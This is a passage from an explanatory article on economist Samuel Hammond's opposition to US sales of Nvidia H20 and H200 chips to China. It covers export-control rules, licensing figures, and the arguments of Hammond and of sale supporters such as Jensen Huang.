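# Samuel Hammond's opposition to selling Nvidia H20 and H200 chips to China

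## The two chips and the American decisions to sell them

Samuel Hammond is chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the American right. He opposed two 2025 decisions by the Trump administration to let Nvidia sell chips to China, first the H20 and then the much more powerful H200. He believes computing power is the main American advantage in artificial intelligence and that the sales give it away.

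### Compute, memory and the four chips

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. Nvidia designs the chips that most developers want, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, also makes it hard for developers to switch to other hardware. The "compute lead" in this debate is how much more AI compute is available to the United States than to China.

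Developers use AI chips for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its data well. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Calculation speed usually limits training, while memory speed matters more in inference because the chip often spends most of its time fetching weights. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed data quickly to the processor. The H200 uses a recent type called HBM3E.

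American export rules score a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The table uses Nvidia's published peak figures, except for the B30A, whose figures come from press reports. The B30A is a reduced version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips that Nvidia proposed for China.

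| Chip | Processing performance (TPP) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Multiple of the 1,600 TPP threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 1.5 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 9.9 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 9.9 |
| B30A | about 30,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | about 19 |

The H20 exceeds the threshold but was free to export until April 2025. Under the October 2023 limits, a score of 1,600 triggers control only if the chip also has enough performance per square millimetre of silicon. The H20 is a large chip with much of its processing power removed, so its performance density is too low. Nvidia set the H20's score at 2,368. At 2,400, a lower density is enough to trigger control, and the H20 would have been restricted.

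The H100 and H200 have the same processor but differ in memory. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from IFP, a Washington think tank that argues for tighter controls, rates the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20. The ratio is closer to 6.7 based on the peak figures in the table.

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power, but it can generate text faster for a single user because it reads memory faster. To produce one token (a word or a piece of one) with a model of 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, a chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. The H20 does that in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in about 21. The calculations take either chip less than half a millisecond, so the H20 is about 19% faster overall. An earlier IFP paper, written while the H20 could still be sold freely, gives the advantage as 20%.

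That advantage shrinks as a chip serves more users at once, because it can read the weights once for all of them but must do separate calculations for each. In this simplified example, the H20 reaches the limit of its processing power at fewer than 40 simultaneous requests, and the H100 at about 300. Training depends even more on processing power, so the H20 falls far behind the H100 there.

The 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth, because inference then played a small part in building frontier models. By early 2025, as IFP pointed out, its role had grown. Developers were using inference to generate synthetic training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Newer "reasoning" models also improve their answers by using more inference on each question. As a result, a chip designed to comply with the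 2023 limits had become useful for frontier work.

Performance per dollar is a better guide to what a developer can build than performance per chip, because developers link thousands of chips into clusters and can make up for weaker ones by buying more. IFP estimated that, per dollar, the H200 delivers 70% of the training performance of the B300, the flagship Blackwell chip, and about the same memory bandwidth. The 70% estimate is for calculations on 8-bit numbers. Blackwell chips can also calculate on 4-bit numbers, which the H200 cannot, and their advantage grows as developers learn to exploit that. Nvidia advertised a thirtyfold inference gain for Blackwell over the H200, but IFP found that this figure compared Blackwell's best case with the H200's worst.

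### The H20: a licence requirement and its reversal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can impose a requirement on a single company this way without writing a new rule. The government cited an existing ban on supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia disclosed the letter on 15 April and expected to write off up to $5.5 billion in inventory and commitments.

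According to IFP, which had called for such a letter shortly before, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. To keep every installation below the legal definition of a supercomputer, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over roughly 500 data centres, with fewer than about 2,700 in each. IFP thought this implausible because companies gain a great deal from concentrating AI chips in one place. Its evidence of an actual breach was more circumstantial, since it inferred one at Tencent from the company's published account of a model it had trained.

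The administration reversed itself within three months. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. On 11 August Trump confirmed that, in exchange for the licences, Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD would do the same for a comparable chip, the MI308. The legality of the arrangement was uncertain because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. At the end of August Nvidia reported that the government had not yet published a regulation to implement the payment. Sales stayed small, partly because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying.

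### Blackwell refused, the H200 approved

Nvidia also wanted to sell China the B30A, a Blackwell chip. In November 2025 the administration decided against it, and Trump said publicly that the most advanced chips would stay in American hands. The decision did not rule out selling the H200, the best chip of the previous generation, Hopper, which also includes the H100 and the H20.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, remained off limits. The approval followed intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to reporting by The Information cited in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

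Approving the H200 was a larger step than restoring sales of the H20, because Nvidia had designed the H20 to meet the export rules and the H200 had never met them. Hopper chips like the H200 were also still used for frontier work in the United States. IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on Hopper chips. The administration argued that such sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Hammond thought the H200 approval was a serious mistake.

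BIS wrote the approval into regulation the next month. Its rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) and in force from 15 January, replaced a "presumption of denial" with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 TPP and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200 as an example, falls just below both limits. The B30A would exceed the TPP limit. The rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so a company cannot design a new chip to fall just within the limits.

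An applicant has to satisfy several conditions before it gets the easier review:

- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips of similar or better quality meant for American users.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test the chips there before export. It may test a sample from each batch.
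- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places, among them Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The volume cap is looser than it may look because it sets no absolute number and applies to each product separately. A seller that has shipped 600,000 units of a chip to American customers could send 300,000 to China. BIS wrote that the conditions should keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply, which is a much weaker aim than preserving a large compute lead.

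The testing condition also gives the government a way to collect its 25%. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, but the rule grants case-by-case review only to exports from the United States; shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. A chip bound for China therefore has to enter the United States first. On 14 January 2026, Trump used a law that allows import restrictions for national security to impose a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips that includes the H200. Chips that stay in American data centres are exempt. The government collects the tariff when the chips arrive for testing. Because the tariff is a charge on imports, it avoids the constitutional problem raised by the 15% payment.

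### The licences

For most of 2026 the public had little idea how many licences BIS was granting. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. Much better figures came on 19 November, when Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export-control statute to publish the records. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), reports requests for 3.4 million AI chips and approvals for more than 879,000, about a quarter.

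Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that the exact total of 879,868 included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies and two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some recipients only after BIS had cleared their licences. The list mainly restricts business with the Pentagon and does not by itself prohibit chip exports, so it did not make the approvals unlawful, but they are awkward for a policy whose stated purpose is national security.

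The total combines Nvidia and AMD chips, so it is not a count of H200s. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) dates the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, so the total includes some from before the January rule and omits any that BIS granted after May. The entries are also labeled "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who oversees BIS, had told Congress that H200 exports were so far "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China.

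In November The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. Three anonymous sources with knowledge of the matter described the pressure, and two of them said he had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections, as Stanciuc notes. If the account is right, it matters for how the January rule works in practice, because the rule leaves each decision to the judgement of BIS and the other reviewing agencies, and the other agencies' objections are one of the few checks on approvals.

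### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting time on them in data centres abroad. Many have done so in Southeast Asia, where they could use chips that Nvidia is not allowed to ship to China at all. On 15 November 2026 BIS announced a rule against this practice, and the rule took effect on 19 November.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at a combined 12,000,000 TPP. About 760 H200s would reach it, which is a small installation by the standards of frontier AI. Operators cannot avoid the requirement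 by dividing the chips among several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that work as one. It also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived.

Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters can avoid this requirement by reporting. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last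 days of the Biden administration that BIS had never enforced.

The Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, drafted the rule, according to BIS's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Agencies don't usually disclose this in a press release, and the disclosure fits reports of a dispute inside the administration. *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of tolerating the illicit flow of Nvidia chips into China. Lutnick answered that tighter restrictions could escalate the trade war.

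None of the changes BIS lists affects the January policy on the H200. As of early December 2026, American rules therefore allow a Chinese company to apply for its own H200s but make it much harder to rent the same chips in Malaysia. Congress is pressing for tighter limits, and on 3 December Libnanews was still asking, in *Nvidia et la Chine* (2026), who really decides on the licences. The White House has also been preparing to name Nvidia one of several "national champions", a status that Wright reports could speed up approval of export licences.

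## Hammond's case against the sales

Hammond argued against chip sales to China before the government had made either decision. His short record on the subject consists of an op-ed, an interview, a post on X and two joint letters, dating from March 2025 to August 2026. Only the op-ed and the post are entirely his own words.

### The op-ed and the interview, spring 2025

In March 2025, Hammond published *U.S. Companies Are Helping China Win the AI Race* in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's. Hammond wrote that most experts he spoke with put China at most six to nine months behind the United States. He thought OpenAI's models still led only because the company had far more computing power. He quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang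 Wenfeng, who had said the year before that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

In the op-ed's central argument, Hammond listed four ingredients of a modern AI system (algorithms, data, chips and energy) and wrote that China matches or leads the United States in all of them except chips. China is far ahead in energy, which he called the next bottleneck. It added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the American grid was at or near its limit. A data centre needs both chips and power, so extra chips are worth most to a country with power to spare. Without export controls, Hammond wrote, China could import leading chips by the millions and have no trouble running them.

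Hammond mentioned the H20 only briefly in the op-ed, as the second chip Nvidia had designed to get around the rules. The first, the H800, followed within weeks of the 2022 controls. Most of the op-ed is about smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had two enforcement officers for all of China and one for Southeast Asia, and Hammond wanted chips bound for Singapore, Taiwan or Malaysia to carry a system that verifies their location.

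Hammond wrote that the controls leaked badly and that China was only months behind. A sceptic could conclude from this that the controls achieve little, but Hammond concluded that the leaks had helped China keep up and that better enforcement would protect the American lead. He may be right, but his evidence was Liang's remark, press reports of smuggling and Nvidia's sales figures for Singapore. He did not estimate how much Chinese progress depended on controlled chips.

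On 8 April, Hammond gave an interview to TBPN, a technology talk show. TBPN's published summary, *Foundation for American Innovation economist Samuel Hammond* (2025), paraphrases his remarks. He argued that winning in AI outweighs almost every other policy concern, and that within four years AI systems will be powerful enough to make today's bad trade policy look trivial. He said hardware was America's only structural edge.

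Hammond's main concern was now the H20, with the $16 billion of Chinese orders waiting to ship. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had signalled that he would restrict the chip, but Hammond thought the department was too distracted by tariffs to act. He said the United States could not let those chips into China, and again cited Liang's statement that hardware was DeepSeek's biggest bottleneck. A week later Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement.

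Hammond also wanted the United States to address its own electricity shortage. He proposed spending $600 billion of tariff revenue on 200 small nuclear reactors of a standard design. The proposal fits his account of the four inputs, because a lead in chips is less useful if American companies lack the electricity to run them.

### The July 2025 letter

After the administration reversed itself on the H20, Hammond and nineteen others signed a 28 July letter asking Lutnick to block the sales. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy, published the letter. The other signatories included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, Oren Cass of the conservative think tank American Compass, and Tim Fist of IFP. Hammond endorsed the letter's arguments by signing it, but he may not have written any of them.

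The signatories first rejected the idea that the H20 was outdated, calling it a "potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities". They wrote that reasoning models had made inference central to progress and that the H20 outperforms even the H100 at inference. They took this comparison from IFP and stated it too broadly, because in the earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous requests.

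The signatories next argued that more chips for China would mean fewer for the United States. The H20 shares many components with Blackwell chips and uses much of the same production and packaging capacity, and American companies were already waiting for Blackwells. The signatories also cited research showing that projected American data centre demand would take 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030. That figure could equally mean that the demand projections are too high, which weakens it as support. The scarcity argument also applies only to chips that Nvidia had yet to make. Blocking the sale of finished H20s would not free any factory capacity, although American buyers might have wanted some of them.

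The signatories acknowledged that the main buyers were nominally civilian companies, but they expected the People's Liberation Army to use the chips and the models that run on them. They pointed to Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces adopt commercial technology. They also cited an American official who told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. Nvidia called the letter's claims "misguided" and denied that China could use the H20 for military purposes (National Review, 2025).

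The last argument was about export controls as a policy tool. The signatories wrote that reversing a ban after three months would confuse allies and could encourage China to ask for more concessions. It might also encourage any of the 24 other countries that needed a licence for such chips to do the same. This argument would apply to any controlled product, whatever its capabilities, that the government released under commercial pressure. The H200 approval, less than five months later, was the kind of further loosening the signatories had feared.

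Two of Hammond's co-signatories went further in the press release, MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s*. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that selling the H20 would remove the bottleneck on Chinese AI. Cass compared the sales to earlier decisions by American companies to transfer technology to China in the hope of a lasting foothold there. He said China discarded those companies once it had its own alternatives. Cass was answering the claim that sales keep China dependent on American technology, a claim the letter did not address.

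### The H200 post and the 2026 letter

Hammond took up that claim in December 2025, after Trump announced the H200 approval. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter article *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular* quotes his X post among responses to the activist Drew Pavlou. Pavlou had asked whether there was any good case for the sale and whether it might at least delay China's move to its own advanced chips. Hammond wrote that there was "zero upside for the US, sorry." At best, he hoped that "China's boomer leadership blocks them for us", but he was not counting on it. In January 2026 Beijing did tell companies to halt their H200 orders, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*, though it later let a handful import some.

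Hammond also predicted that, "at minimum", Chinese chipmakers would buy H200s, strip out the HBM3E memory, reverse engineer it and put it into chips made by Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Reusing the memory would give Huawei a one-off supply, limited by the number of H200s that Chinese companies bought. Reverse engineering could help Chinese manufacturers for longer by teaching them to make such memory themselves.

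The prediction answers Pavlou's question by reversing the dependence argument. If Hammond is right, selling the H200 would speed up the development of Chinese alternatives. The harm would not depend on Chinese AI developers wanting the chip, since a chipmaker could buy it for the memory alone.

Hammond's most recent statement is a letter of 27 August 2026 to U.S. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise, both Republicans. He signed it with Chris Griswold of American Compass and Steve Chartan of Heritage Action, a conservative campaign group. In the letter, which appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), they wrote that legal sales of advanced chips to China were worsening "serious supply constraints" on American and allied AI while strengthening Chinese AI. They also quoted the administration's own AI Action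 Plan, which called for denying adversaries advanced compute.

The three men asked for legislation where the 2025 signatories had asked Lutnick to change his mind. They wanted the annual defence bill to include three measures that House committees had already passed by large majorities:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the existing restrictions on the most advanced chips into law. It would allow sales of other advanced chips only if they did not help an adversary's military or reduce American supply or computing capacity.
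- The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips to carry location verification, which Hammond had proposed in his 2025 op-ed.
- The MATCH Act would bring allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones.

The request seems milder than "zero upside" would suggest, because none of these bills bans the H200 by name. But few H200 sales could pass the test in the AI OVERWATCH Act if a regulator agreed with the signatories that the legal sales were already reducing American supply.

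### The argument in five premises

Hammond has not set out his case step by step, but his statements fit together as follows.

1. **Leading in AI matters more than almost any other policy aim.** He said this in the TBPN interview. In the op-ed he gave the reason: AI that matches or exceeds people at everything is "just around the corner", and processing power may then bring very fast economic growth and a decisive geopolitical advantage.
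2. **A shortage of compute limits Chinese AI.** He stated this in the op-ed and the interview, and relied both times on Liang.
3. **The United States leads in compute, and has no other structural advantage.** He stated this in the interview. The op-ed's comparison of the four inputs supports it.
4. **The sales narrow that lead.** That extra chips would strengthen China is his own claim, implied in the op-ed. That they also leave fewer for American companies comes from the two joint letters. The transfer of memory to Huawei comes from his post.
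5. **Nothing the United States gains makes up for the loss.** He stated this about the H200. That he thought the same of the H20 is an inference from his opposition to selling it.

The letters expand on the fourth premise. Suppose that Nvidia can make only a fixed number of chips and that American companies would buy all of them. Each chip sold to China then adds one to the Chinese total and takes one from the American total, so the gap shrinks by two. If the chip would otherwise have gone unsold, the gap shrinks by one. BIS wrote its January 2026 rule to prevent the first case by requiring that sales to China not delay American orders. The August letter shows that Hammond did not think this had solved the problem.

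The fifth premise is not literally true, because the government takes a quarter of the proceeds and Nvidia earns a profit. Hammond presumably meant that the sale has no strategic benefit. His argument needs only the weaker claim that the gains are smaller than the loss, which depends largely on the first premise. If AI is about to decide which country dominates, a few billion dollars of revenue hardly matters. Someone who expects AI to be an important but ordinary technology would give more weight to the revenue and less to the loss.

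Hammond's case also depends on an unstated assumption that refusing to sell leaves China with less compute. It would fail if Chinese companies could make up the difference by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or buying from Huawei. Hammond wrote about smuggling and renting in the op-ed, and he demanded enforcement to try to make the assumption true.

### Why an advocate of exports would hold back chips

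Hammond does not oppose exports in general. In an April 2025 essay for *The New York Times*, he urged the United States to raise its export capacity. In the TBPN interview the same month, he accepted the case for rebalancing American trade and objected mainly to the speed and disorder of Trump's tariffs. He said the best outcome would be for countries to gradually cut their tariffs on each other to zero. He blamed the trade imbalance with China on Beijing, which holds down household consumption and dumps the surplus goods abroad.

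AI chips are among the most valuable things the United States has to export. The August 2026 letter comes closest to explaining why Hammond opposes selling them to China: "Advanced compute offers enormous economic advantages we should not trade away." On this view, a chip is a means of production, and what China could do with it matters more than the price Nvidia gets. The op-ed's claim that compute may soon turn into rapid growth and military strength fits this view.

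The scarcity argument implies a further reason, though Hammond did not make the connection. Raising export capacity means producing more, but when factories are already at their limit, selling a chip to China only changes who receives it. His exception is also narrow. He objects to selling advanced chips to an adversary rather than to all foreign sales, because the August letter treats a shortage of compute among American allies as a problem too.

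Hammond already judged other industries by their strategic value. In the interview he called the return of manufacturing a national security imperative rather than a jobs programme, and suggested a subsidy law for batteries modelled on the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories.

### Hammond and his institute

The Foundation for American Innovation now lists Hammond as both its chief economist and its director of AI policy (*Samuel Hammond*, 2026). He signed the August 2026 letter as director of AI policy, alongside senior staff of two other organisations. The letter, which urges House leaders to join "the wider conservative coalition", is the closest thing in his record to an institutional position. The 2025 letter is weaker evidence of an institutional position because it gives affiliations mainly to identify people, and it lists several signatories under government jobs they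 had already left.

In September 2025, the institute also republished *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China*, a *City Journal* article against selling either the H20 or the B30A. It offers two fallbacks that are absent from Hammond's own statements. The administration could limit exports to H20s that Nvidia had already assembled, or give American buyers the right of first refusal.

But the institute's staff differ in emphasis. Dean Ball, a senior fellow who had helped draft the AI Action Plan, testified to a House subcommittee in November 2025. In *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball (2025) said that his views were his own and not the institute's official position. He set aside the debate over chip controls and argued for tighter limits on the machines that make chips. He also said that controls on AI chips threaten the worldwide base of software and developers on which Nvidia's and AMD's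 leadership depends, a risk that Hammond does not mention in his statements.

The institute filed Ball's testimony under "Public Filings", the heading it later used for Hammond's letter, so listing the letter there does not make the position he signed official policy. Hammond speaks as the head of the institute's AI work, and its publications lean toward his view, but its fellows are evidently free to weigh the drawbacks differently.

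## The case for selling

Supporters of the chip sales share Hammond's aim of keeping the United States ahead in AI, but they think withholding chips would eventually cause it to lose that lead. None of them appears to have responded to Hammond by name, so their arguments address the position he shares with other critics.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, has made the case most often. He has a large financial interest in it, since he values the Chinese AI market at $50 billion a year, but his assessment of the competition is close to Hammond's. Five days before Trump approved H200 sales to China, Huang said at CSIS, a Washington think tank, that China has twice as much energy as the United States, builds data centres far faster and is well ahead in open models, which anyone can download and run (*NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, CSIS transcript,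 2025). He put American frontier models about six months ahead and American chips "generations ahead". Hammond wants to withhold chips because they are the one American advantage, while Huang wants to sell them because he thinks a chipmaker stays ahead by having the most customers.

### Keeping Chinese developers on CUDA

Huang explained this reasoning in *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls*, which Ben Thompson published in his technology newsletter Stratechery in May 2025, a month after the government restricted the H20. Huang said that a platform with more users attracts more developers, whose software makes the platform more useful, so more people buy it. He also said that half of the world's AI developers are in China, and that if they have to leave CUDA, their work will improve a Chinese platform instead.

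He uses the figure of one half loosely. In the same interview he said that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese and that many of them work at American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An export ban does not stop those researchers from using American chips.

Aaron Ginn, chief executive of the data-centre company Hydra Host, made a similar case that July in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *Don't Surrender China's AI Market* (Ginn, 2025). He argued that buying a PlayStation does not turn the buyer into Sony, and that a Chinese company that buys Nvidia's hardware likewise still depends on Nvidia's software.

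Huawei's chips use a different platform from Nvidia's, called CANN. In December 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, warned in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* that switching between platforms is slow and expensive. The difficulty of switching protects Nvidia for now, but once Chinese developers have moved to CANN, it will discourage them from coming back.

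By March 2026 Huang was applying the argument beyond China. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he said that Chinese open models will spread to the United States, Southeast Asia and Europe. American hardware will be ready to run them if Chinese developers build them on Nvidia's platform, but models designed for Huawei's chips could help Huawei win customers around the world.

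The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged Huang on this in April 2026, pointing out that Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. He added that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China for years without locking in their customers. Huang replied that moving a model to different chips takes a lot of work, and that people change computing platforms far less easily than car brands. His answer applies better to small customers than to large ones. A company in the Middle East may well buy whatever hardware runs a free model best, but the main Chinese buyers of H200s are companies like Alibaba and Tencent, which have the engineers to switch.

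### Denying Huawei a protected market

Huang compares the chip restrictions to American policy on 5G, the mobile network technology. He told the CSIS audience that the policy had isolated Huawei in China, where it had a billion phone users to itself, and that Huawei used them to grow before exporting its technology to countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. On 1 December 2026, he repeated the comparison before two House committees that were examining Nvidia's export safeguards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G", he said, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

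Huang also told CSIS that China's chip industry was doubling every year, while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30%. At those rates, an industry a tenth the size of its rival would catch up in size in about five years. But the doubling may not last, and Chinese chipmakers could still lag technically because they cannot buy the machines that make the most advanced chips.

Jensen Huang's favourite evidence is Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, which he said in October 2025 had fallen from 95% to zero (Fortune, 2025). American policy explains only part of that fall, because by then Washington had agreed to license the H20 and Beijing was discouraging companies from buying it.

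Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that future AI systems will increasingly divide their work between data centres and devices such as phones, cars and factory equipment. Huawei's devices are already common in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. On this argument, data centres there will keep buying American chips as long as they are clearly better, but if Huawei's chips become nearly as good, its devices will give customers a reason to buy the whole system from Huawei. The article recommends selling China "highly capable (though not the most capable)" chips to weaken its incentive to catch up.

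The case for selling is also financial. In *Letting US Companies Sell Second-Tier Chips to China Is the Right Move*, published in July 2025, Daniel Castro argued that every dollar spent on Nvidia's chips is one that rivals such as Huawei don't receive. Nvidia expected $15 billion in revenue from China in the second half of that year, and Castro argued that such earnings pay for research into the next generation of American chips.

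These arguments assume that Nvidia's sales replace Huawei's. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. If Huawei has unsold chips, the H200 does take a sale from it, but China gains less computing power because the buyer would otherwise have used Huawei's chips. In the short run, then, the sales hurt Huawei most when they reduce the American compute lead least, so both sides' arguments depend heavily on how many chips Huawei can make.

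### Whether China can manage without American chips

Supporters also doubt that a ban would hold China back much. Castro cited estimates that Chinese data centres were using only about 30% of their computing capacity. ITIF also described a surplus, and put China's share of the world's capacity at about a quarter, compared with 44% for the United States. Neither source separates chips fit for frontier AI from other chips. A general surplus is also hard to reconcile with the size of China's H20 orders in early 2025.

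Huang relies more on energy. He told Patel that China has so much power that it can simply link together more older chips, and the electricity they waste would matter little. Chinese factories use a 7-nanometre process, which is several generations old, but Huang said the resulting chips are "essentially Hopper" and that developers had trained most of today's models on Hopper.

Patel answered that China must still manufacture enough of these chips, and that its spare power makes each imported chip more useful. Hammond used the same fact in his op-ed to argue for controls. Huang replied that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips and just had a record year.

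Supporters of the sales disagree widely about the size of the gap. ITIF's figures imply that the United States has less than twice China's capacity, while Patel cited estimates of about ten times. Huang said that the United States has 100 times more than anywhere else, though he called China's compute "enormous" in the same conversation. If the 100-times figure is right, a few hundred thousand H200s would improve China's position much more than if ITIF's figures are right.

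The two men argued longest about what extra compute would let China do. Patel said he did not know whether the sales were a good idea and was taking the other side for the sake of argument. His example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had just declined to release publicly because it could find serious security flaws in widely used software. Patel argued that more compute had let an American company build such a model first, which gave others time to repair their systems. He also said that an attacker who can run a million copies of such a model is more dangerous than one who can run a thousand.

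Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing capacity, and that China already has this capacity in abundance. He thinks that China passed the worrying threshold some time ago, so a ban can no longer prevent the danger, and that talks between American and Chinese researchers would do more good. Patel said he was not assuming a threshold and that any additional compute helps. Patel has the better argument, at least on running models, because a country with more chips can run more copies.

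Patel also asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to beat Huawei's if China would do just as well without them. Huang replied that buyers take the only option they have when there is no better one. That explains why Huawei sells more under a ban, but leaves open whether its customers get as much computing power for their money. Pressed further, Huang accepted that the sales would give China computing power ("So what?") and said the benefits to the American platform were worth it. This is easier to defend than the claim that the sales make no difference. In *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*, the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026) wrote that Huang's answers "fell flat".

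### The White House's defence

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defended the H20 decision on CNBC the day after Nvidia announced it. Lowe's *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025) reports that he called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said the United States should not sell China its best ones. Selling the older chip would still "deprive Huawei" of business, according to Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). "Deprecated" fairly describes the H20 for training but not for inference.

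Two weeks later Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, told Fox News that if China couldn't buy American chips, it would make its own and might set the world standard. *White House Adviser Defends Nvidia Chip Sales to China Amid Bipartisan Skepticism* (Pan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the United States has "to win that horse race". Pan also reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave a different justification, saying the H20 sales were part of a deal in which China would ease its controls on rare-earth magnets. If so, the government was giving up something of value for the magnets, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that selling the chips was good strategy in itself.

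The administration could not defend the H200 as a weak chip in the same way, and it now put more weight on Huawei's strength. Officials had concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, according to a press report that the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted in a letter to Lutnick. The Huawei system links 384 chips and the Nvidia system 72 Blackwells, so Huawei needs more than five chips to match each of Nvidia's. Huawei can compete this way only if it can make very large numbers of chips.

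The government's share of the revenue was another attraction. Trump said he first asked for 20% of the H20 sales and settled for 15% (Fortune, 2025). Treasury Secretary Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that want to sell sensitive technology to China.

### Earlier controls and changing rules

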